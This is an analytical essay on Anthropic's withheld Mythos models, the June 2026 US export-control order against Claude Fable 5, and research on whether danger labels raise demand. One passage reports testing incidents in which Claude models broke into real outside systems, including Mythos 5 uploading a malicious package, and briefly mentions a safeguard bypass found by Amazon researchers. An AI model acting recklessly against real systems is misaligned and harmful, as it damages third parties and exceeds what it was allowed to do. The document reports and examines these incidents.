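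He has not withdrawn his May verdict in any of these posts. His opinion of AI tools in general has improved a great deal since the years when he complained about invented reports, and he wrote this autumn that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He now complains about volume. In late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife was worried about his working hours. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. The volume of findings was therefore already harming the people who keep common software safe, even without an attacker, and Anthropic was only one source of those findings.

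### Small models and 271 fixes

AISLE also claimed that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, anyone could already use part of the capability that made Mythos dangerous. Epoch AI took the point seriously, because many defenders or attackers could run cheap models in parallel on different parts of a program.

Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, though. A model that flags a faulty piece of code when shown it may also flag thousands of sound ones, and its user would then have to check them all. Khlaaf's question about false alarms therefore applies to the small models at least as much as to Mythos. The small models' results also don't weaken the evidence on building exploits, which was the larger part of Anthropic's reason for limiting access.

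Mozilla's experience points the other way from curl's. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws for a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found for an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is stronger evidence than a count of candidates, because Mozilla's engineers had to agree that each flaw was worth fixing. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no new types of flaw.

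The comparison with Opus 4.6 still doesn't isolate the model's contribution. Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time, with more practice and more free use, and Epoch AI's worry about spending applies here too. Firefox is also many times larger than curl, so it had more room for undiscovered flaws. The Firefox and curl results are consistent if Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but had less of an advantage in code that other tools had already searched.

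### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Some critics suggested that Anthropic withheld the model for the more ordinary reason that it lacked the computers to serve everyone. The model was certainly expensive to run. AISI allowed it 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated company network. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing members, an attempt that used them all would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount.

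The timing of the general release also somewhat supports the critics. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it needed "highly robust safeguards" before a general release, and that it had not developed them and, as far as it knew, neither had anyone else. It released a safeguarded model a week later. It may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote that, or it may have settled for weaker ones. New computers arriving that month would explain the date just as well.

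A shortage of computing power does not explain who got access, however. A company with too few computers would normally raise its prices or start a waiting list, and would favour paying customers. Anthropic offered free use to organisations whose software many other people depend on, including volunteer projects that could never have paid the full price. A shortage doesn't explain the later restrictions either. By October Anthropic was blocking certain hacking-related requests for ordinary customers and loosening the blocks for security professionals who had proved who they were. To save computing power, it would have limited total use instead of particular kinds of request.

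A shortage may still have affected the price or the date, but only Anthropic knows how much spare capacity it had in April. The shortage explanation is an alternative to Anthropic's stated motive, but it wouldn't change AISI's results, since a model can be both dangerous and too expensive to sell widely.

### After the general release

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, on general sale. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, released the same day, modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, and they returned on 1 July.

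The April warning concerned a model of this class without such safeguards, so the release did not test it. GPT-5.5 was not a good test either. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had sold it to the public without causing a catastrophe, but it was much weaker at building exploits. Epoch AI thought that if the Mythos models' abilities became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

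The next evidence of danger came from accidents during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

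These incidents settle one doubt that AISI had left open, because the targets were real organisations rather than a simulation without defenders. They do not show how the models would fare against a well-defended target. They also do not show how well Fable 5's safeguards work against criminals, because no customer was misusing the models. In April, Anthropic had warned mainly about hostile people getting such a model, but here the models were still in their developers' hands, so limiting who could buy them would have made no difference.

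## What happens when a government restricts an AI model?

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, but the company could not sell the withdrawn models, and its published results show no clear gain from the ban.

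### Off the market for eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing members for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

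The government issued the order because it learned of a report by Amazon researchers showing a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out, so it had more to lose than most from a false alarm.

| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
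| 9 June | On general sale | Selected Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved US organisations | Preview for a small group known to the government |
| 1 July | Back on general sale | Back, with wider access still under discussion | Still a preview |
| 8 July | On general sale | Restricted access | Government reported to approve a broad launch |

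The government restored some access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5 only. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

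Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these went to an older model instead. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick reports of misuse and computing power for official research. Fox Business could not establish why officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

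### A letter to one company

The department used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as a fairly regular way of stopping sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The text of the letter to Anthropic became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it.

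Lawyers thought the department had stretched the law. It relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreign person in the world. It also treated the use of a model as an export, although someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer while the model stays on the computers that run it. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

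The government could reply that a model's answers can be used to copy its abilities. In *distillation*, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the same rules let companies give finished programs to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer with enough time could reconstruct the source code. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government withdrew it a week later.

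Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public record gave the security finding some factual basis because of the models' reported hacking ability. Anthropic had produced much of that record itself. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's new interest in reviewing AI models to the April announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own label thus helped bring about an official one, which also covered a version that Anthropic considered safe to sell.

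### How much danger did the weakness add?

Rozenshtein summarised the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, and that the weakness made a cyber weapon usable. He said that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

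Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It had said at launch that no developer could make such safeguards perfect. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

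Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same results, which is what matters for marginal risk. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the ban kept nothing in the report from a Chinese intelligence officer, who could have used Kimi. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued more generally in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading.

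Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and they covered only what Amazon had reported, so they don't show what a more determined person could have got out of Fable 5 by the same route. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the finding of flaws, and the company acknowledged the exploit demonstration eighteen days later. The Commerce Department had banned the model, but Anthropic reported that the department's own testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

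The dispute put Anthropic in an awkward position. In April it had publicly warned how dangerous a model of this class could be, and in June it had to persuade officials that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than competing models. Fable 5's safeguards reconcile the two claims. But in the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, a claim that both warns officials and impresses customers.

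### Security or punishment?

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been fighting since February, so some commentators suspected that the order was a punishment. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated it on social media, writing that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that each passing day proved it right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking ability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

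The government then intervened with OpenAI as well. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman announced this as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the episode showed Anthropic was not a special case.

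Officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model even though it had signed a contract with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. That weakens the theory that the government was only retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch. But if Sacks is right, Anthropic had also received a request first and turned it down. Officials may have had a real security concern and also enjoyed acting on it against Anthropic.

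### Voluntary, with a threat behind it

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days. He stated in it that nothing in that part authorised a compulsory licence. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a licensing system exists anyway. He made the case at length for the think tank and again in Lawfare on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

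Conner thinks the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government forced one company's models off the market, got another to limit its launch, and then approved the second company's full release, as Axios reported on 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the rules for the voluntary review and kept them secret. Developers who saw what happened to Anthropic know the risk of refusing, so Conner calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

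OpenAI did consent, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step. But according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, it objected to making this kind of government process the "long-term default". Two companies in one summer are a small sample from which to infer a system. Anthropic's own account supports Conner, though. On 30 June Lutnick announced that nobody needed a licence for Mythos 5 any longer, yet Anthropic wrote that day that it was still working with the government on which additional Glasswing members could have the model. It was consulting officials about its customers as if it still needed their permission.

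Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects that Congress set no rules for doing so. He points out that officials using secret criteria could give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic wants something similar. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside tests show to be too risky. Some in the industry who had bet on Trump's hands-off approach now missed the previous administration's rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

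### A public number and a secret one

When the government restricted Apple's G4 in 1999, anyone could look up the limit of 2,000 MTOPS and work out a computer's rating from a published formula. Anthropic had no such figure, because the letter named two models and set no threshold for others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the threshold for the voluntary review is classified. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers and who may read it among the open questions.

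The evidence was also harder to check in 2026. Exporters, officials and an auditor had argued about the computer rule publicly before Congress, using figures that each side could dispute. The 2026 case rested on a private report, and outsiders had only conflicting descriptions of it from Sacks and Anthropic.

A public number can still be a poor measure, as MTOPS was. The equivalent in AI rules is the amount of computing used to train a model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls this measurable but only a first screen, because developers can stay under the limit and then improve the model with further training that takes little computing. In June, officials asked a more relevant question, whether people could use the product to mount attacks, but outsiders could not check their answer.

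Anthropic has proposed a scale that might help and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each weakness in a model's safeguards on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion, which measures marginal risk. That would suit Anthropic, but outsiders could dispute a published score more easily than a verbal briefing.

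### The Pentagon's other label

After Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon formalised the designation the following week. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that other government contractors might have to give up Claude as a result.

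Supply-chain rules are meant to keep out suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was therefore about trust in Anthropic, not the power of its models. A statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) called it a "category error" to use such a tool on an American firm for keeping its safeguards. A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In August it ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

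Downloads of the Claude app rose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 3 March that Claude had passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time that week, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Appfigures estimated that Claude had about 149,000 downloads on 2 March and ChatGPT had 124,000. Similarweb estimated that Claude had 11.3 million daily users on phones that day, up from about 5 million at the start of February. ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* gives the Appfigures and Similarweb figures. Anthropic claimed more than a million sign-ups a day, but the three research firms had no obvious reason to overstate the app's growth.

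The label can't explain all of Claude's rise in the App Store. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026), Claude ranked 131st in Apple's American store at the end of January and was in the top 20 for much of February. It was already sixth in the middle of the week that ended with the Pentagon's announcement, and first by that Saturday. OpenAI also announced its own Pentagon agreement late on 27 February, and *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributed the change to people boycotting ChatGPT over that agreement. Both announcements came on the same day and pushed users toward Claude, so their effects can't be separated using the download figures.

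The new users seem to have been rewarding a moral stand. The closest thing to praise for Claude's abilities came from a Pentagon official, who said it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

The label also cost Anthropic business. It lost partnerships with defence contractors, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

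### Is a ban the best advertisement?

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has claimed that being regulated as "too dangerous" is the best marketing for selling to businesses. Hugging Face distributes freely downloadable models, so he has a stake in how people see companies that withhold theirs. The reasoning is plausible, since a manager who hears that the government fears a product may worry about competitors getting it first. The surge in March is not evidence for his claim, because it came mostly from consumers downloading a phone app, and the label that preceded it had nothing to do with dangerous abilities.

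Anthropic's revenue was higher after the ban, but there is no sign that the ban boosted it. Anthropic gave its annual rate of revenue as $47 billion in May, and it was above $65 billion in July, after the ban, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The rate had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew by roughly 39 per cent a month up to May and 18 per cent a month from May to July. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the slowdown doesn't show that the ban did harm.

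Quarterly results don't support Delangue either. The ban fell entirely within the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third, with Fable 5 back on sale, revenue reached $17 billion but growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to computing costs rather than weak demand. The ban covered only the newest models, which had been on sale for three days, so these totals could easily hide a modest effect in either direction.

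Business customers may hesitate to build a sales system on a model that can become unavailable on a Friday evening, even if they are impressed that officials fear it. Firms with no foreign staff lost the service too. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to trace every internal tool that relied on the banned models and to prepare for similar bans on other models.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not advertise their restrictions as Apple had with the G4. Anthropic apologised to its customers, and OpenAI's chief executive called his company's limited launch bad news. Apple could still use a joke to sell the G4 in some markets, but Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 to anyone for eighteen days.

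Anthropic was even gloomier in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, where it warned investors of "material revenue losses" from the February measures and "significant reputational harm" from actions like the June order, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its views on AI safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Lawyers list many possible risks in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warnings don't prove that customers left.

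While the ban was in force, FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. It expected disclosure to cause more of the delay than lost demand, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice.

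## Do danger labels sell products?

Delangue's claim about bans is one version of the common belief that people want a product more when someone tells them it is too dangerous for them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested parts of this belief, mostly on students choosing films, snacks and limited editions. They often found a modest effect on what people wanted, but little or none when the product was useful or when people had other information to judge it by. Anthropic's sales rose enormously around the time it withheld Mythos Preview, but the rise had begun months earlier.

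A danger label can make a product look powerful and get it into the news, and it could raise demand in other ways. Withholding a product makes it scarce, and forbidding it may make people want it out of defiance. People may also assume that whatever a company keeps secret must be good.

### Limited editions

Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, combined 416 results from 131 studies of how scarcity affects shoppers. Scarcity can arise because the seller limits the supply, because other customers have bought most of the stock, or because an offer is about to expire. Ferrari limits supply by building fewer cars than it could sell, and an AI developer does so by withholding a model.

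Across all products, limited supply raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.39 standard deviations. A shopper who had heard that supply was limited would be keener to buy than one who had not about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if limited supply had no effect.

The effect depended heavily on what was for sale. Limited supply raised purchase intentions by 0.55 standard deviations for products people buy for pleasure, but the estimate for useful products was close to zero (−0.02). That estimate rests on only ten results from 943 people, so the true effect could be a modest rise or a modest fall. However, useful products became more attractive (by 0.41) when they were scarce because other people had bought them. Presumably, buyers took the demand as a sign that the product works.

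Businesses buy AI models mainly because they are useful, so limiting the supply of Mythos Preview may have done little to attract them. Scarcity caused by high demand may have done more, because a manager who reads that a service is overloaded learns that other firms are using it. In *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, Nolan (2026) recalled in May that Anthropic had told Fortune that growing demand was straining its computers at peak hours.

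Barton and colleagues also found that limited supply worked better for purchases people think hard about (0.50) than for casual ones (0.26). That suggests it could help sell software, since companies usually think hard about software contracts. But limited supply also worked better for products other people can see the owner using (0.49) than for less visible ones (0.14). Clients can see a Power Mac G4 on a designer's desk, but they can't see which language model a firm's accounting program uses.

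Most of these results come from students, and 178 of the 193 results on buying intentions come from hypothetical studies. The other 15 gave a similar average. Even so, people who tell a researcher they would buy a product may not actually buy it.

In four online shopping experiments, *Beyond the Shelf* found that some scarcity messages made people more inclined to look for the same product from other sellers. Some of the demand that a danger label creates may likewise go to competitors. Only Anthropic sold Mythos Preview, but a manager who learned from its announcement that AI could find dangerous flaws could buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

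### Forbidden films and fatty cheese

Psychological reactance is the theory that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back, often by wanting the forbidden thing more. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested this in 1996 with warning labels on violent films. According to Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof's *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (2012), 360 college students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films.

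Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* describes three experiments. In the first, warnings increased interest in violent programmes, especially when they came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. In the second, the effect was strongest among people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". In the third, adding "viewer discretion is advised" to a note that a programme contained some violence made the programme more attractive.

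The Surgeon General result suggests that an official label may attract people more than a self-declared one. A smaller experiment from 1992 is consistent with this. Its 65 students ranked nine rock albums, and those told that one album was the only one declared legally obscene in Great Britain ranked it higher than the other students did. Apple's writers applied the same reasoning when they quoted the Pentagon.

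Gosselt and colleagues doubted that these results would hold in a shop. Most of the experiments had given people a bare description of the product and a very prominent warning, often in capital letters between asterisks. Gosselt's team showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs and games, with or without the usual small age ratings and warning symbols. The symbols did not make the products more attractive to pupils aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15. An earlier American study with real album covers found that a warning about explicit lyrics made albums less attractive to pupils.

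The label seems to matter most when people have little other information. Someone choosing between two AI models on general sale can try both and ask colleagues, so a label should make little difference. But in April 2026 most people could not try Mythos Preview. They had a striking warning and a short description, which is close to what Bushman and Stack gave their students.

Age and sex may matter too. A 2003 meta-analysis of ratings and warnings on films, games and music, described by Gosselt and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.25 among males and almost none among females. The labels' appeal peaked at about age 22 and then declined. Most people who approve software budgets are older than that, and they have to justify the purchase to colleagues.

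People can also want a product and still not choose it. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998), 360 students rated how much they wanted to taste three kinds of cream cheese and then picked one to eat. One group saw a label with the share of calories that came from fat, another saw that information plus a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label.

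Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese slightly more than those who saw only the fat content, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They did not want it more than students who saw no label, so Bushman's conclusion that the warning "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" goes too far. When students had to choose a cheese, those who saw either label picked lower-fat cheese than those who saw none.

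Bushman's explanation is useful for thinking about AI. People often say that television violence harms other viewers but not themselves, which is harder to claim about the fat in their own food. A hacking tool mainly endangers strangers, as viewers believe violent television does. A buyer may therefore find the warning exciting without feeling at risk, though that may change once the company's lawyers consider who would be liable for an accident.

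### Papers that used to be secret

Withholding a product also keeps its details secret, and people tend to trust secret information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this in the context of American foreign policy. In one, people gave more weight to secret than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

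*Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an article in which the researchers describe the other two experiments. In one, people read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified, and most readers thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned. In the last experiment, people read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan, and those who believed it had been secret thought the officials who used it had made wiser decisions.

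Richey (2013), *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, which is not a large difference. In the article's comments, Dick Heuer, a well-known writer on intelligence analysis, objected to calling the preference a bias because nobody had shown that secret reports were no better than public ones.

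Heuer's objection also applies to danger labels. The researchers assigned the word "classified" at random, so in their experiment it carried no information. But governments do keep some of their best information secret, and companies do withhold some of their strongest products. It is reasonable to infer that a withheld product is powerful as long as companies rarely withhold weak ones.

Anthropic announced that it had found thousands of flaws, but described only a few and withheld the rest. Governments do something similar when unnamed officials tell reporters part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues, using two survey experiments, that such partial disclosures can raise support for military action because people infer that the action is succeeding. The examples Anthropic chose may have encouraged readers to assume that the unpublished flaws were equally impressive.

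But secrecy does not always win people over. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found in a survey that people generally disliked governments negotiating in secret. They minded less if the talks involved sensitive information and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. By that standard, the public should forgive a company more readily for hiding unpatched flaws than for hiding its tool's false alarm rate.

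### "Itself a sufficient reason"

The Mythos announcement soon persuaded people who had never used the model. Two weeks later, Katherine Forrest, a former judge who co-chairs the AI practice at the law firm Paul, Weiss, wrote in the *New York Law Journal* that some people's doubts about whether AI was merely a bubble now belonged in the dustbin of history. The arrival of a model too powerful for public release was "itself a sufficient reason" to say so, she wrote in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026).

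She argues that the model must be very powerful because Anthropic withheld it, and that AI is therefore not a bubble. AISI's tests gave good support to the first inference, but the second would fail even if Mythos Preview were everything Anthropic said, because a bubble depends on the price investors pay. British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would transform the country, and many of them still lost their money because they had paid too much for the shares. A model that a company will not sell is also weak evidence that AI companies will earn what investors expect.

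Forrest compared Mythos to defendants she used to sentence, who would claim that the offence they were caught for was their only one. She also suspected that other models, perhaps Chinese ones, already had similar abilities. But she trusted Mythos's developer, Anthropic. She urged lawyers to take the company at its word, and cited its frankness about the model's bad behaviour as evidence of "extraordinarily responsible and ethical standards". Admitting faults makes a company more believable, and may also make people more likely to believe its claims about how good the product is.

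The warning also reached people whom advertising rarely reaches. Forrest reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with leaders of the largest American banks, and held a separate call with technology executives from Apple, Google, Microsoft and xAI. AI companies want banks as customers, and the two officials were telling bank leaders to pay attention to one AI company's product.

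### Anthropic's rise

At first glance, Anthropic's finances in the spring of 2026 suggest that the publicity worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026), published on 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement, reported that investors had offered to value the company at more than double its February valuation of $380 billion. By late May, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

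But sales had been growing just as fast before the announcement. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, LatestLY (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The label cannot have caused that growth. News of the model had leaked in March, but the quarter was nearly over by then.

The table compares each valuation with annualized revenue at the time. The February revenue figure is an estimate that assumes steady growth from the end of 2025 to 7 April.

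| 2026 | Valuation | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February, funding round | $380 billion | about $16 billion (estimated) | 24 |
| Mid-April, investors' offers | about $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| Late May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

Investors were paying roughly the same price for each dollar of sales before and after the announcement, so Anthropic became more valuable mainly because it was selling more. If February's revenue was really $14 billion, that month's ratio of valuation to sales would also be 27, and the small rise in April may mean nothing.

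The label could still have raised sales after 7 April, if customers who could not get Mythos Preview bought Anthropic's other models instead. Revenue did rise by more than half between then and late May, but the label was not the only possible cause. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year and had doubled its weekly users since January. The number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year on Claude had also doubled since February, to more than 1,000. Nolan listed the arrival of Mythos, Claude Code and a surge in consumer users as sources of the company's momentum.

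Revenue can even rise by accident. An anonymous consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after forgetting to limit its employees' use. Willison (2026) pointed out that an annual rate projects recent sales over a full year, so this mistake would add $6 billion to it. If the story is true and Anthropic counted that month, the mistake would account for about a third of the increase from $30 billion to $47 billion.

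Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, the month of the announcement, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The timing suggests a link to the announcement, but those customers could not buy Mythos Preview. OpenAI reached an $852 billion valuation in March without withholding anything comparable, so investors were evidently eager to back AI companies in general.

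There was also no quiet period before the warning to compare with the months after it. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces six months that began with a 19,000-word essay of warnings, continued with the fight with the Pentagon, and ended with the government's June order. A company may also time its announcements to coincide with good news. The statement that gave the $30 billion figure also covered a large chip deal with Google and Broadcom.

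The Glasswing partners are also weak evidence of demand. Anthropic let them use the model free at first, and some, such as Amazon and Google, had already invested in the company or done business with it. A better test would be to compare purchases by similar firms that had and had not heard the warning, or to ask new customers why they signed up.

### What the alarm cost

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model. In October, Amodei defended the company's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not put them on general sale until June, and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

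Anthropic probably did lose something by the delay, though Amodei was arguing his own case and any developer would have needed part of the four months to test and prepare a new model. Anthropic itself said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at building exploits. A company whose advantage lasts less than a year loses a good deal by keeping its product off the market for part of that time.

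Even after the release, ordinary customers got less than the headlines had led people to expect. Toohey (2026) reported in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* that Claude Fable 5 sent questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Security engineers and chemists will run into this far more often than novelists. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use that strictness to promote their own models.

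A public warning can count against a company that later has an accident, because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger. But a company can also be sued for not warning people. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026) mentions a Florida lawsuit which alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch for legal liability, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers if AI systems fail. It also advised them to ask whether stronger safeguards could limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

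The political damage is harder to measure, because Americans have many reasons to dislike AI, including its effect on jobs and the data centres it needs. In polls, more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, and most think it is moving too fast. The companies' own warnings may have contributed to these fears, but the polls do not show how much.

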